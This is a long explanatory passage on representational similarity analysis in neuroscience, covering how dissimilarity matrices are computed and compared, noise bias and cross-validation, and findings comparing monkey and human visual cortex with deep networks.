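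One way to relate a network to the brain is to predict the response of each neuron or voxel from a weighted sum of the network's units, but fitting the weights requires responses to a separate set of stimuli. RSA can skip this step because it compares only the distances between response patterns. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* that these distances summarize the whole population but don't show which voxel or neuron responded to what.

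### Second-order isomorphism

The idea predates brain scanning. In 1970 the psychologists Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman asked how something in the mind could correspond to an object without resembling it. The brain's representation of a square need not be square, but it should have more in common with the representation of a rectangle than with that of a green flash or the taste of a fruit. They called this second-order isomorphism, a match between the relations among objects and the relations among their representations.

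Shimon Edelman built a theory of vision on this idea in the 1990s. He proposed that the visual system represents how similar shapes are to one another rather than the geometry of each shape. A few modules would each respond most to one reference shape and less to shapes that differ from it, so their responses together would represent an object by its similarities to the reference shapes. According to *Examining Similarity Structure*, Edelman and colleagues also applied the idea to functional MRI data. They used multidimensional scaling, which places stimuli on a map so that the distances between them match their dissimilarities as closely as possible. The map derived from voxel patterns in visual cortex closely matched the one derived from people's judgements of similarity.

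Nikolaus Kriegeskorte, Marieke Mur and Peter Bandettini turned this into a general method in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008). They proposed converting the response patterns from each source into a table of dissimilarities, the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), and comparing the tables. Unlike Edelman's theory, the method makes no assumption about how the brain works, so a researcher can measure the distances between response patterns whether or not the brain uses them.

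### Computing the matrix

Take the invented table from the first section, in which the response patterns are (4, 0, 0) for face 1, (4, 2, 0) for face 2, (0, 4, 0) for the house and (0, 0, 4) for the car. The squared Euclidean distance between two patterns **x** and **y** is

*d* = Σ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²

where the sum runs over the units. Face 2 and the house differ by 4 in neuron 1, by 2 in neuron 2 and not at all in neuron 3, so their squared distance is 16 + 4 + 0 = 20. Doing the same for every pair gives the RDM.

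| | Face 1 | Face 2 | House | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1 | 0 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| Face 2 | 4 | 0 | 20 | 36 |
| House | 32 | 20 | 0 | 32 |
| Car | 32 | 36 | 32 | 0 |

The matrix is symmetric and has zeros on its diagonal, so *K* stimuli yield *K*(*K* − 1)/2 separate distances. Four images give 6 distances, and 92 images give 4,186. Researchers often divide each distance by the number of units so they can compare areas of different sizes.

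These distances describe how the patterns are arranged, which is called the representational geometry. If the noise is equally large in every direction, the geometry determines how well a linear readout could tell any two stimuli apart. For example, if each neuron's response varies independently with a variance of 1, the best readout could tell face 1 from face 2 from a single showing 84% of the time, and face 1 from the house 99.8% of the time. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen (2019), in *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations*, add that the geometry does not determine how the arrangement is rotated relative to the neurons' axes.

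### Choosing a distance

Many studies fill in the matrix with the correlation distance instead of the squared Euclidean distance. The correlation distance is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns across the units, and it ignores how strong a pattern is overall. Suppose a dim picture of face 1 produced the pattern (1, 0, 0). Its squared Euclidean distance from the original picture's pattern would be 9, more than the distance between the two faces, but its correlation distance would be 0.

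That suits a researcher who cares about which units respond rather than how strongly, but it is a problem when responses are weak. If two stimuli drive no units at all, their measured patterns contain only noise. Two such patterns have a correlation of about 0 and therefore a distance of about 1, the same as between face 2 and the house. The matrix then shows a large difference between two stimuli whose measured responses differ only by noise.

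Computing a correlation also subtracts each pattern's average across units, and some researchers do this step alone. The patterns (5, 5, 5) and (2, 2, 2) have a squared distance of 27 before this step and 0 afterwards. Removing the average makes sense if a separate analysis covers overall activation, or if the units are voxels, because each voxel pools many neurons, which exaggerates differences in overall activation. But if an area responds to faces only by becoming more active everywhere, removing the average erases the difference between its responses to faces and to other objects.

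The Mahalanobis distance accounts for noise by changing the scale and axes so that the noise is equally large in every direction and uncorrelated between units, then taking the Euclidean distance. Suppose that the noise is independent between neurons, with a variance of 16 in neuron 1 and 1 in the others. Each squared difference in neuron 1 then counts for a sixteenth as much. The squared distance between face 2 and the house falls from 20 to 5, close to the 4 between the two faces, and the house and the car become the pair farthest apart. The Euclidean matrix describes the average responses, whereas the Mahalanobis matrix describes how easily a later stage could use a single response to tell the images apart. Because the choice of distance can change the result, a paper's description of an area's "geometry" is incomplete if it doesn't name the distance.

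A neuron's spike count usually varies more when its average is higher. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* (Schütt, Kipnis and colleagues, 2023) introduces a distance measure that accounts for this by assuming a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean.

### Comparing the matrix with a model

A model RDM contains the distances that a hypothesis predicts. It may come from a layer of a network, from people's similarity judgements, or from a simple hypothesis such as "this area separates faces from objects". That hypothesis predicts a distance of 0 between the two faces and between the house and the car, and a distance of 1 for the other four pairs. The units are arbitrary, so only the relative sizes matter.

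Nili and colleagues recommend comparing only the order of the distances, because a scanner may stretch large and small distances by different amounts. This loses less than one might expect. With many stimuli, the order of the distances nearly fixes the whole arrangement apart from its size and orientation. Their preferred measure is Kendall's tau-a, which considers every pair of distances and asks whether the model and the data put them in the same order:

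*τ*ₐ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The six distances in the example form 15 pairs. The model predicts a difference in 8 of them, since each of its two small distances can be compared with each of its four large ones. The distance between the faces (4) is smaller than all four of the others, as the model predicts. The distance between the house and the car (32) equals two of them, is smaller than one and larger than one. So 5 pairs agree with the model, 1 disagrees, and tau-a is (5 − 1)/15, or about 0.27. With the Mahalanobis distances above, the same model would score 0, because the distance between the house and the car is then the largest.

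The model fails mainly because neurons 2 and 3 respond differently to the house and the car, so a model in which the two faces are alike and all other pairs are equally different should do better. The table compares both models with a third, in which all four images are equally different.

| Model | Kendall's tau-a | Pearson correlation | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces against objects | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.87 |
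| Only the faces are alike | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| All images equally different | 0 | Undefined | 0.92 |

The Pearson correlation compares the sizes of the distances as well as their order, but ignores any constant added to all of them. The cosine similarity also takes the zero point into account, so a predicted distance of 0 means that the two patterns should be identical. Because all distances are positive, cosine similarities tend to be high. A score of 0.87 for "faces against objects" is unimpressive if a model with no structure scores 0.92. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, therefore advise researchers who use cosines to include this model as a baseline.

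Some rank correlations can favor models that predict many equal distances. Suppose that six measured distances are all different. A detailed model orders 12 of the 15 pairs of distances correctly and 3 wrongly, so its tau-a is 9/15, or 0.6. A model with two small and four large distances predicts an order for only 8 pairs and gets all of them right, so its tau-a is 8/15, or 0.53. Tau-b, a common variant, adjusts for ties by dividing the second model's 8 by about 11 instead of 15, which raises the cruder model's score to 0.73, above the detailed model's 0.6. In simulated data, Nili and colleagues found that Spearman's rank correlation, which has a similar weakness, ranked two simple category models significantly above the model that had generated the data. Tau-a ranked the true model first.

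### The choice of stimuli

An RDM describes only the stimuli in the experiment. If the experimenter had left out face 2, the three remaining distances would all be 32, and the matrix would give no reason to group any of the images together. Adding stimuli can also hide structure. Suppose the experimenter adds ten more faces with patterns like the first two. There are now 91 distances: 66 between faces, 24 between a face and an object, and 1 between the house and the car. The models "faces against objects" and "only the faces are alike" differ only in that last distance, so they would receive almost the same score, even though only the first treats the house and the car as similar.

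Nili and colleagues favour sampling the range of possible stimuli richly. A large set alone doesn't separate category from appearance. Faces, for example, also share shapes and colours, so a model of categories can succeed because of those features.

### Reweighting a model's features

A network may contain the right features in the wrong proportions. If it has 500 units for textures and 20 for faces, textures will dominate its RDM, even if the brain's responses depend on the same features in a different mixture. Researchers therefore often fit a weight to each feature or group of features before comparing the matrices. Squared Euclidean distances make this simple, because the total is the sum of the contributions from each feature:

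*d* = Σ *w*ₖ *d*ₖ

where *d*ₖ is the squared distance due to feature *k* alone and *w*ₖ is its weight. The weights can't be negative, since making a feature stronger or weaker never brings together stimuli that the other features keep apart.

A model might have one feature for faces, one for houses and one for cars. Setting the weights on the house and car features to 0 gives the "faces against objects" matrix, and making all three weights equal gives the matrix in which only the faces are alike. Changing the weights raises the Pearson correlation from 0.51 to 0.89, although the features are the same. Schütt and colleagues consider such fitting appropriate when a model isn't meant to specify how common each kind of tuning is. But the reweighted model tests only whether the network has suitable features, which is a weaker hypothesis than that it uses them in the same proportions as the brain.

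Flexible weights can also fit noise, so researchers have to fit them on some stimuli and people and test them on others. Dividing the stimuli leaves RSA with fewer distances to test. If 12 stimuli are divided into three test sets of four, each set contains 6 distances, so the tests use only 18 of the 66 distances in the full matrix. The other 48 are between stimuli in different sets. Schütt and colleagues repeat the analysis with different random divisions and correct for the extra variation that the divisions introduce.

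### Why noise increases distances

If an experimenter shows the same picture twice, noise will make the distance between the two measured patterns greater than 0, even though the true responses are identical. Noise tends to increase the distance between patterns because, in a space with many axes, most of the noise is at right angles to the line between them, and a shift in that direction makes the distance longer.

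Suppose independent noise with a variance of 1 affects each of the three neurons in the example. The difference between two measurements of a neuron contains noise from both, so its variance is 2. The squared distance is the sum of the squared differences for the three neurons, so this bias raises its expected value by 6. It rises from 4 to 10 between the faces, and from 32 to 38 between face 1 and the house.

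Because all six distances increase by the same amount, their rank and Pearson correlations with a model stay the same on average, but the ratios between them change. The true squared distance from face 1 to the house is eight times that from face 1 to face 2, but in the noisy matrix it is only 3.8 times as large. Cosine similarity is also distorted. If the noise variance were 10, every distance would rise by 60. The structureless model's score would then rise from 0.92 to 0.99, overtaking the model in which only the faces are alike, whose score would fall to 0.95.

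Uneven noise can reverse the order of the distances. Suppose the experimenter has to discard most showings of face 2, so that its average response has a noise variance of 6 while the others still have 1. The squared distance between face 2 and the house rises by 21, from 20 to 41, while the squared distance between face 1 and the house rises by only 6, from 32 to 38. The house now appears closer to face 1, although it is actually closer to face 2, and no type of correlation between matrices can correct this.

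### Cross-validated distances

The bias arises because squaring a noisy difference multiplies the noise by itself. Cross-validation avoids this by measuring the difference twice, in separate parts of the data such as two scanning runs, and multiplying one measurement by the other:

*d* = Σ *a*ᵢ *b*ᵢ

where *a*ᵢ is the difference between the two stimuli in unit *i* in the first run and *b*ᵢ is the difference in the second. With more than two runs, the researcher averages the result over all pairs of different runs.

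The true difference between face 1 and face 2 is (0, −2, 0). Suppose the first run gives (2, −3, −1) and the second gives (−1, −2, 0). Squaring and summing within each run gives 14 and 5, an average of 9.5, close to the biased value of 10 predicted above. Multiplying the two runs element by element and summing gives −2 + 6 + 0 = 4, the true squared distance. A single pair of runs will seldom give exactly the true value, but the errors cancel on average because the noise in the two runs is as likely to have opposite signs as the same sign.

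If two stimuli produce identical responses, the cross-validated estimate falls below 0 about as often as above it. A squared distance cannot be negative, so researchers prefer the word "dissimilarity" for this estimate. Replacing the negative values with 0 would bring the bias back.

Cross-validation can be combined with the Mahalanobis distance. Nili and colleagues describe a version that fits a linear decoder to each pair of stimuli in one half of the data and measures how clearly it separates them in the other half. This measure distinguishes large distances better than the decoder's accuracy does. In the example with a noise variance of 1, a decoder would be about 99.8% accurate for face 1 and the house and 99.9% for face 2 and the car, even though the squared distances are 32 and 36.

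Cross-validated distances are less precise than ordinary ones. With *M* runs, the part of their variance that comes from multiplying noise by noise is *M*/(*M* − 1) times as large, which is double with two runs but only 11% more with ten. Diedrichsen and colleagues tested whether cross-validation is worth this loss of precision in a simulation with four conditions. One model grouped condition 1 with 2 and condition 3 with 4, while the other grouped 1 with 3 and 2 with 4. The simulated data contained only noise, but the noise in neighbouring conditions had a correlation of 0.15, as it might if a scanner recorded them in a fixed order. Shared noise partly cancels when one pattern is subtracted from another, so neighbouring conditions looked slightly more alike. As a result, the first model fitted better in 76.8% of simulations when ordinary distances were used, although neither model was right.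 Each model fitted better half the time with cross-validated distances.

When the simulated data followed one of the models, ordinary distances identified it 65.1% of the time on average, and cross-validated distances did better with more than two runs. But when the noise was independent, ordinary distances with a Pearson correlation were always more accurate, although their advantage shrank with many runs. Cross-validation therefore mainly protects against uneven or correlated noise. It also makes the zero point meaningful, which is essential for choosing between models that predict the same groups but different ratios of within-group to between-group distances.

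Even unbiased distances can have correlated errors. The distance from face 1 to face 2 and the distance from face 1 to the house both depend on the measurement of face 1, so an error in that measurement affects both. If there are no true differences and the noise is independent, the errors in two distances that share a stimulus have a correlation of 0.25. Diedrichsen and colleagues correct for this with a "whitened" comparison, which gives less weight to combinations of distances that vary a lot by chance. In earlier simulations, tests that ignored the dependence chose the correct model 3 to 12% less often than the best possible test. The correction matters more with more stimuli. With 40, the average of all the distances varies 40 times as much as most other combinations. For ordinary distances with independent noise, the whitened cosine is identical to linear centred kernel alignment (CKA),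 which machine-learning researchers use to compare networks.

### False structure within a scanning run

Correlated noise can distort similarity matrices in real functional MRI data. In *Representational structure or task structure?*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) reanalysed an experiment in which people saw overlapping pictures of a face and a house and made judgements about one of the two. There were 16 conditions, and the rules of the task meant that some conditions often followed particular others. In the similarity matrix for the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes, the conditions fell into clear groups that matched these rules. Correlated noise could produce such groups, so they don't by themselves show that the area represents the rules.

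Random numbers put through the same analysis produced a matrix that looked almost the same as the one from the real data. It accounted for 84% of the variation between pairs of conditions in those data, give or take 12 percentage points. Other brain areas had shown a similar structure.

The cause is how researchers estimate the patterns. The blood-oxygen response to one event usually lasts more than 12 seconds, so the responses to successive events overlap, and a regression has to divide the combined signal between them. If noise leads it to assign too much of the signal to one event, it assigns too little to the other, so the errors in the two patterns are correlated. In the simplest case, with only two conditions and random noise, the correlation between the errors is the negative of the correlation between the expected responses. If the expected responses have a correlation of 0.5, the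 errors have a correlation of −0.5, and noise adds twice as much to the squared distance as it would if the responses did not overlap.

Skipping the regression doesn't help, because noise in functional MRI changes slowly, so measurements made close together in time share some of it and look more alike. Cai and colleagues took scans of people at rest and analysed the raw patterns as if those people had been doing the task. The matrices again showed structure, and the researchers could predict about half of it from the timing of the imaginary events and the slow changes in the noise. A related problem affects comparisons between brain areas. Henriksson and colleagues had earlier found that two areas' RDMs look very similar when they come from the same trials but not when they come from separate ones, because the areas share fluctuations unrelated to the stimuli.

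Comparing patterns only across runs removes most of this false structure, because the noise in one run is independent of the noise in another. Correlations between runs still underestimate the true similarity, since noise increases the variance of each pattern, and a condition may even appear more similar to another condition than to itself. For experiments that have to compare conditions within a single run, Cai and colleagues developed a method that estimates the similarity structure directly from the scanner's signal, without first estimating a pattern for each condition. It greatly reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it when the signal is very weak. The simplest protection is to vary the order of the conditions thoroughly across people.

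The white-noise analysis shows that the original matrix could not have been evidence that the orbitofrontal cortex represents the task. The region may still represent it.

### The noise ceiling

Even a model that predicts the true distances perfectly would not have a correlation of 1 with a measured RDM, because the measurements are noisy. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the score that the unknown true model would achieve on the same data. Nili and colleagues calculate upper and lower limits for it from how well the RDMs of different participants agree.

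Researchers estimate the upper limit of the noise ceiling by putting everyone's RDMs on a common scale, averaging them, and finding the average correlation between this group RDM and each person's own. No single model RDM could have a higher average correlation, because the group RDM is fitted to these same people. For the lower limit, researchers compare each person's RDM with the average of everyone else's. This underestimates the ceiling because an average of a limited number of people still contains noise.

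The gap between the limits can be wide in a small group. Suppose four people's matrices have nothing in common. Each matrix makes up a quarter of the group average, so it correlates with that average at about 0.5, which is the upper limit. Its correlation with the average of the other three is about 0, which is the lower limit. A model that scored 0.3 would fall between the limits even though the matrices share no structure for it to explain.

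If the best model falls below the lower limit, it misses consistent structure in the data. If it reaches a ceiling far below 1, the researcher needs better measurements rather than a better model. But the ceiling measures only how far people agree. Real differences between people lower it, because no single model can match them all. The order of a task can raise it by imposing the same false structure on everyone's matrices. A model that reaches the ceiling has therefore accounted for whatever the participants' matrices share, including any artefact.

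### Generalising to new people and new images

The least demanding statistical test is for any relation between a model and the data. The researcher shuffles the stimulus labels of one matrix many times and counts how often the shuffled version scores as well as the original. This takes more than a few stimuli, as the example shows. Four images can be ordered in 24 ways but divided into two pairs in only three. Pairing the two faces gives a tau-a of 0.27, pairing face 1 with the car gives 0.13, and pairing face 1 with the house gives −0.40. The correct labels score best, but they would do so by chance one time in three. Nili and colleagues' software requires at least 20 stimuli for this test.

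A significant correlation between a model and the data proves little. In one simulated experiment, all but one of the models correlated significantly with the data, although several of the correlations were very small. To learn about the brain, researchers have to compare models with one another, usually by calculating the difference between two models' scores for each person and testing whether it is consistently above or below 0.

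This test supports conclusions about other people looking at the same images. Researchers usually want to draw conclusions about objects in general, and their images are only a sample. Schütt and colleagues simulated the consequences using two models that performed equally well over 1,000 stimuli. Each simulated experiment used a smaller random selection of the stimuli, on which one model happened to fit better. Everyone in the experiment saw the same selection, so the same model fit everyone's data better, and adding people made the test more likely to report a difference that would disappear with new images. With 40 simulated people, the test found a significant difference in 60% of experiments, whereas a valid test should do so in no more than 5%.

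The solution is to treat the stimuli as a random sample too. A bootstrap simulates repeating the experiment by drawing stimuli at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculating the scores for each draw. A draw from the example might contain face 1, the car and face 2 twice. The researcher leaves out the distance between the two copies of face 2, which is 0 by definition, and uses the other five distances. The spread of the scores over many draws shows how much the scores depend on the choice of stimuli.

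Drawing new people and new stimuli at the same time raises a further complication, because each kind of resampling already includes the measurement noise. Suppose that the variance in a model's score is 1 from the choice of people, 2 from the choice of stimuli and 3 from noise, so the true total is 6. Resampling only people gives 1 + 3 = 4, and resampling only stimuli gives 2 + 3 = 5. Resampling both gives 1 + 2 + 3 × 3 = 12, because the noise enters three times. A test based on 12 would be valid but would miss many real differences. Schütt and colleagues combine the three results as

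2 × (4 + 5) − 12 = 6

which recovers the true total. In their simulations, the corrected test kept false positives below 5% and detected differences more readily than the uncorrected one.

Even this test can generalise only to the kinds of stimuli that the chosen images fairly represent. Experimenters have often picked objects by hand, isolated them on plain backgrounds and divided them evenly between categories. Resampling 92 such pictures estimates what would happen with other pictures selected in the same way, not with the things a person or monkey sees in a day.

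## What the method has found across species, brain areas and models

Distances between response patterns are worth comparing only if they reflect something about the objects. One way to check is to use objects whose similarities the experimenter sets in advance. Op de Beeck, Wagemans and Vogels (2001) did this in *Inferotemporal neurons represent low-dimensional configurations of parameterized shapes*, seven years before RSA was named. They drew 24 closed outlines in three groups of eight. Within each group, they varied only two numbers that control how the outline bulges. They chose the values so that the eight shapes formed a square when plotted by those numbers, with one shape at each corner and one in the middle of each side.

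One study recorded 124 IT neurons in two monkeys shown three groups of shapes, and calculated the distance between the neurons' response patterns to every pair of shapes. For each group, a two-dimensional map accounted for more than 99% of the variation in these distances. The shapes ran around the map in almost exactly the designed order, with sharper angles at the corners than along the sides, so the map resembled a square more than a circle. Most individual neurons did not separate the three groups, and many responded about equally to shapes that look quite different, but the distances across the whole population placed every shape with its own group.

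The map did not match the design perfectly. In one group, for example, the neurons were more sensitive to one of the two numbers than to the other, and two people and two other monkeys showed the same bias when they judged how alike the shapes were. The neural distances also predicted the monkeys' judgements better than a pixel-by-pixel comparison of the images did, so they reflected how the animals saw the shapes as well as the shapes' physical differences.

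### The same 92 images in monkeys and people

In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) used RSA to compare two species and two kinds of measurement at once. The monkey data came from an earlier experiment by Roozbeh Kiani and colleagues, who showed two monkeys more than 1,000 images while recording 674 IT neurons, one at a time. Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected 92 of these images, all of isolated objects on a grey background, and showed them to four people in a scanner. For each person, they used the 316 IT voxels that responded most strongly to images in separate runs.

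For each species, the researchers calculated the correlation distance between the patterns for every pair of images. The resulting matrices for the two species had a correlation of 0.49, and none of 10,000 random shufflings of the image labels produced a correlation as high. The researchers then clustered the images without using any information about their categories. In both species, the largest division was between animate and inanimate objects, with fruit and vegetables on the inanimate side. Faces and bodies formed separate groups among the animate objects, and the face group included animals that look very different from people.

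The match did not come only from these broad groups, as the correlations within smaller sets of images show.

| Pairs of images compared | Correlation between monkey and human distances |
|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.49 |
| Both animate | 0.51 |
| Both inanimate | 0.20 |
| One animate, one inanimate | 0.19 |
| Both of human bodies or body parts | 0.53 |
| Both of human faces | −0.05 (not significant) |

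It took both data sets to show that monkey and human IT share categories. The monkey recordings had already revealed categories in the activity of IT neurons, but human IT might not have had the same ones. Groups of voxel patterns in the human scans alone might have depended on how voxels pool neurons. Because an artifact of one method is unlikely to produce the same arrangement in the other, the agreement also suggests that distances between voxel patterns preserve some of the distances between neural patterns.

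Disagreements are harder to interpret because both the species and the instrument differed. The lack of a match for human faces might mean that people and monkeys represent individual human faces differently. It might also reflect the difference between electrodes and scanners, or noise, since there were only 12 human faces and 66 distances between them.

The result also reveals little about individual neurons. Kriegeskorte and colleagues point out that a population can separate categories even if none of its cells responds to every member of one category and to nothing else. Suppose five neurons respond to five animals and five tools. Each animal activates four neurons and each tool activates one, with a different neuron left out for each animal and a different neuron active for each tool. Every neuron responds to four animals and one tool, so none separates the categories. But the squared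 distance between any two animals, or any two tools, is 2, while the distance between an animal and a tool is 3 or 5. The matrix would show two clear groups, and it would also show two groups if each neuron responded to all the animals and no tools.

It is also unclear whether the groups reflect categories or appearance, because animals tend to share features such as eyes and rounded outlines. Jozwik, Kriegeskorte and Mur (2016), in *Visual features as stepping stones toward semantics*, tested both explanations on the human data. They built one model from 114 category labels, such as "mammal", and another from 120 visual features, such as "tail" and "circular". With fitted weights, the two models predicted the distances in IT about equally well, and combining them gave no significant improvement. The information shared by the labels and features was therefore enough to explain what either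 model could. However, categories explained people's judgements of how similar the objects were significantly better than features did.

### Early comparisons with deep networks

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also tested several simple models of vision on the 92 images, and none reproduced the categories in IT. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte (2014) tested 37 model representations in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*. Most came from models with little or no training on labelled images, and eight were the layers of AlexNet, a 2012 network trained to classify objects using 1.2 million labelled photographs.

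The table gives Kendall's tau-a between each model's distances and those in IT. The noise ceiling for the human data ran from 0.26 to 0.48. The researchers could not estimate a noise ceiling for the monkey data because they had only two monkeys.

| Model | Human IT | Monkey IT |
|---|---|---|
| 27 models with little or no labelled training, combined | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, layer 1 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
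| AlexNet, layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Animate–inanimate readout from layer 7 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| All AlexNet layers and three readouts, reweighted | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Layer 7 matched human IT best of AlexNet's layers but stayed just below the ceiling. It separated animate from inanimate objects less strongly than IT does, and human from animal faces more strongly. To correct these differences, the researchers trained three linear readouts on 884 other images to detect animate objects, faces and bodies respectively. They then fitted a weight for each of the eight layers and three readouts so that the combined distances matched those in human IT, and tested the weights on images they had not used for fitting.

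Only this reweighted model reached well into the range of the ceiling. The researchers gave it an advantage by fitting its weights to the same four people they tested it on, but it did just as well on the monkeys, whose data they hadn't used for fitting. The same procedure lowered the score of the 27 weaker models to 0.13, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the improvement. AlexNet evidently contained suitable features in the wrong proportions.

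The full fit is less impressive than it sounds, however, because data from only four people leave the noise ceiling too wide for a strict test. The scores also depend heavily on the distinction between animate and inanimate objects. The animate–inanimate readout, which gives each image one number, matched human IT as well as all of layer 7 did, partly because half the images showed animate objects.

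### Dimensions that many networks share

Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte concluded that a model of IT might need intensive training with category labels. Many later networks learn similar representations without labels, which weakens this conclusion. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* looked for what such networks have in common. A dimension here is a direction in the response space, and each image's score on it is a weighted sum of the units' responses. It need not correspond to any one unit.

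The researchers used principal components analysis to extract more than 200,000 dimensions from networks that differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training task. They scored each dimension on universality, which was how well the other networks' responses could predict it, and on brain similarity, which was how well the voxel responses of eight people could predict it, using 872 photographs that all eight had seen. Most dimensions scored close to zero on both. A small set scored high on both, and almost no dimension resembled the brain without also appearing in many networks.

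Dimensions with high variance tend to be easier to predict, which could produce this relationship by itself. Controlling for each dimension's rank by variance lowered the correlation between the two scores from 0.61–0.68 to 0.29–0.40, so variance explains only part of the relationship. Untrained networks also had dimensions in common because they had processed the same photographs, but these shared dimensions resembled the brain much less.

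The researchers then reduced each trained network to its ten, or even five, most universal dimensions and repeated an ordinary RSA. The scores stayed at least as high as before and on average rose slightly. A few shared dimensions can therefore produce nearly all of a network's measured similarity to visual cortex, which helps explain why networks with very different designs often match the brain about equally well.

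Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, asked what such dimensions contain. For each of 162 networks, they calculated the similarities between 22,248 object images and broke these down into 50 dimensions. Volunteers looked at the images that scored highest on a sample of these dimensions. They saw no clear theme in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal. Most of the universal dimensions grouped images by meaning, such as animals or food, rather than by colour or texture alone.

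Networks with more universal dimensions also predicted activity in monkey IT better. A network's architecture, size and accuracy had no reliable effect on how universal its dimensions were, but the training task mattered in one comparison. Among networks with the same architecture and training images, those trained to classify objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions.

### A common geometry across human brains

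RSA normally compares people who have seen the same images. If their geometries are similar enough, it should be possible to match them without any shared images. The invented table from the first section shows why. Suppose a second person's four response patterns have the same six distances as the first person's, but nobody knows which pattern belongs to which image. The two patterns with a squared distance of 4 between them must be the faces. Face 2 must be the one that also has a squared distance of 20 from another pattern, which must be the house. The remaining pattern must be the car.

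Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, applied this idea to real scans. They used data from the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, each of whom saw thousands of photographs that the others did not. For each person, they trained an encoder to compress the voxel patterns so that repeated showings of a photograph gave similar results. They then sorted each person's compressed patterns into clusters, matched clusters between pairs of people using the distances among each person's clusters, and searched for the rotation that best aligned the two sets.

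They tested the alignment on 515 photographs that all eight people had seen. For each photograph, they took one person's rotated pattern and ranked another person's 515 patterns by their distance from it. The pattern for the same photograph ranked first 78% of the time, compared with 0.2% by chance. Combining the pairwise rotations into one common space for all eight people raised this to 82%. A rotation fitted using shared photographs reached 88%, so fitting with the distances alone achieved most of that accuracy.

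A rotation leaves distances unchanged, so its success suggests that the eight geometries are similar. But everyone's data passed through the same kind of encoder, which may have made them more alike. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that finding the right photograph doesn't prove that all the distances match. In fact, the correlation between two people's distance matrices averaged 0.63. Like any match between distances, the result doesn't show whether the brains contain similarly tuned neurons.

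*Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2025) reports that the variance of the dimensions in visual cortex falls off smoothly over nearly four orders of magnitude, and that people share dimensions across this whole range. This seems to conflict with the finding that five or ten dimensions are enough for a network to match the brain.

A calculation shows how both can be true. Suppose a code has 1,000 independent dimensions, and the *n*th has 1/*n* the variance of the first. The first ten hold only 39% of the total variance. But a correlation between two RDMs depends on how much the distances vary from pair to pair. If responses along each dimension are normally distributed, each dimension contributes to this variation in proportion to the square of its variance, so the first ten account for 94% of it. The other 990 would barely affect the RSA result, even if two people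 shared every one of them.

### Differences along the visual hierarchy

The geometry can be similar across people and still differ between brain areas. Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared human IT with early visual cortex by ranking all the distances in each area from 0 to 100. In IT, pairs of one animate and one inanimate object ranked 36 points higher on average than pairs of two animate or two inanimate objects. In early visual cortex, the difference was at most 7 points.

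The two areas' matrices still correlated at 0.38. The researchers attributed this to similarities in shape, which affect early visual cortex and carry over into IT. Because both matrices came from the same scans, noise common to the two areas may also have contributed.

*Why All Roads Don't Lead to Rome* (Ghosh, Chorghay and colleagues, 2025) compared brain areas by how quickly the variance of their dimensions falls off. In most areas along the ventral stream of the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset, the *n*th dimension had a variance close to 1/*n* of the first, as in the calculation above. Several higher areas, including parts of the temporal lobe in front of the main visual regions, did not follow this rule, and most of their information about the images lay in a limited number of dimensions.

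Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the higher areas are specialised for particular tasks. As evidence, they report that a network trained without labels showed the 1/*n* type of pattern, but lost it after further training to name objects. This shows that specialisation can remove the pattern in a network, but not that it does so in the brain. Scanner signals are often weak towards the front of the temporal lobe, which could also make the pattern harder to detect there.

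### Matching a brain as well as another brain does

No two brains are identical, so it may be unreasonable to expect a model to match one perfectly. In *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test*, Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) propose that a model should match a brain as well as another brain of the same species does. The test is named after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's, but it requires a model's internal responses to be indistinguishable as well as its behaviour.

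To apply the test, a researcher chooses a measure of dissimilarity, such as one based on RSA or on predicting the responses of individual neurons, and calculates it between every pair of animals, then between the model and each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no difference between the two sets of values and the model's values are not systematically larger.

A model can look better when judged against how well one animal's responses predict another's. If a model predicts 63% of the repeatable variation in a monkey's responses, it leaves 37% unexplained, but if another monkey's responses predict only 70%, the model has reached 90% of that standard. Feather and colleagues report that models have reached about this level for the monkey IT recordings of Majaj and colleagues, some human functional MRI data and mouse visual cortex. They conclude that new experiments would be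 more useful than small improvements on these data. Models still fall well short in parts of the monkey frontal cortex and in human areas for hearing and language.

If an experimenter records few neurons or shows few images, two animals will appear less alike, and a model will pass the test more easily. Feather and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend checking whether the similarity between animals rises as more data are added.

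The number of animals also matters. With two monkeys, there are at most two comparisons between animals, one in each direction, and two between the model and an animal. Even if the model did worse in both, a rank-based test would give a probability of one in six, so it could never find a significant difference. The judgement would then depend only on whether the model's values look larger. A stricter test would check whether the two sets are close enough to count as equal, as Rey and colleagues did with concept cells.

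Results also depend on the measure. Marcos-Manchón and colleagues fitted the final layers of four networks to each person's compressed brain responses and repeated their search for the right photograph. The best network ranked it first 51% of the time, compared with 82% for another person's brain, so by this measure these networks do not yet match a human brain as well as another human brain does. The networks had the advantage of a more flexible mapping, fitted using each person's responses to thousands of photographs, while the comparison between brains benefited from passing both sides through the same kind of encoder.

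## How the tuning of neurons fixes the geometry of the population

Kriegeskorte and Wei explain that the tuning of all the neurons determines the response pattern to every stimulus, and that these patterns determine the distances between them. The distances do not determine the tuning, so two brains can have the same distances without having similarly tuned neurons.

### Rotating the example table

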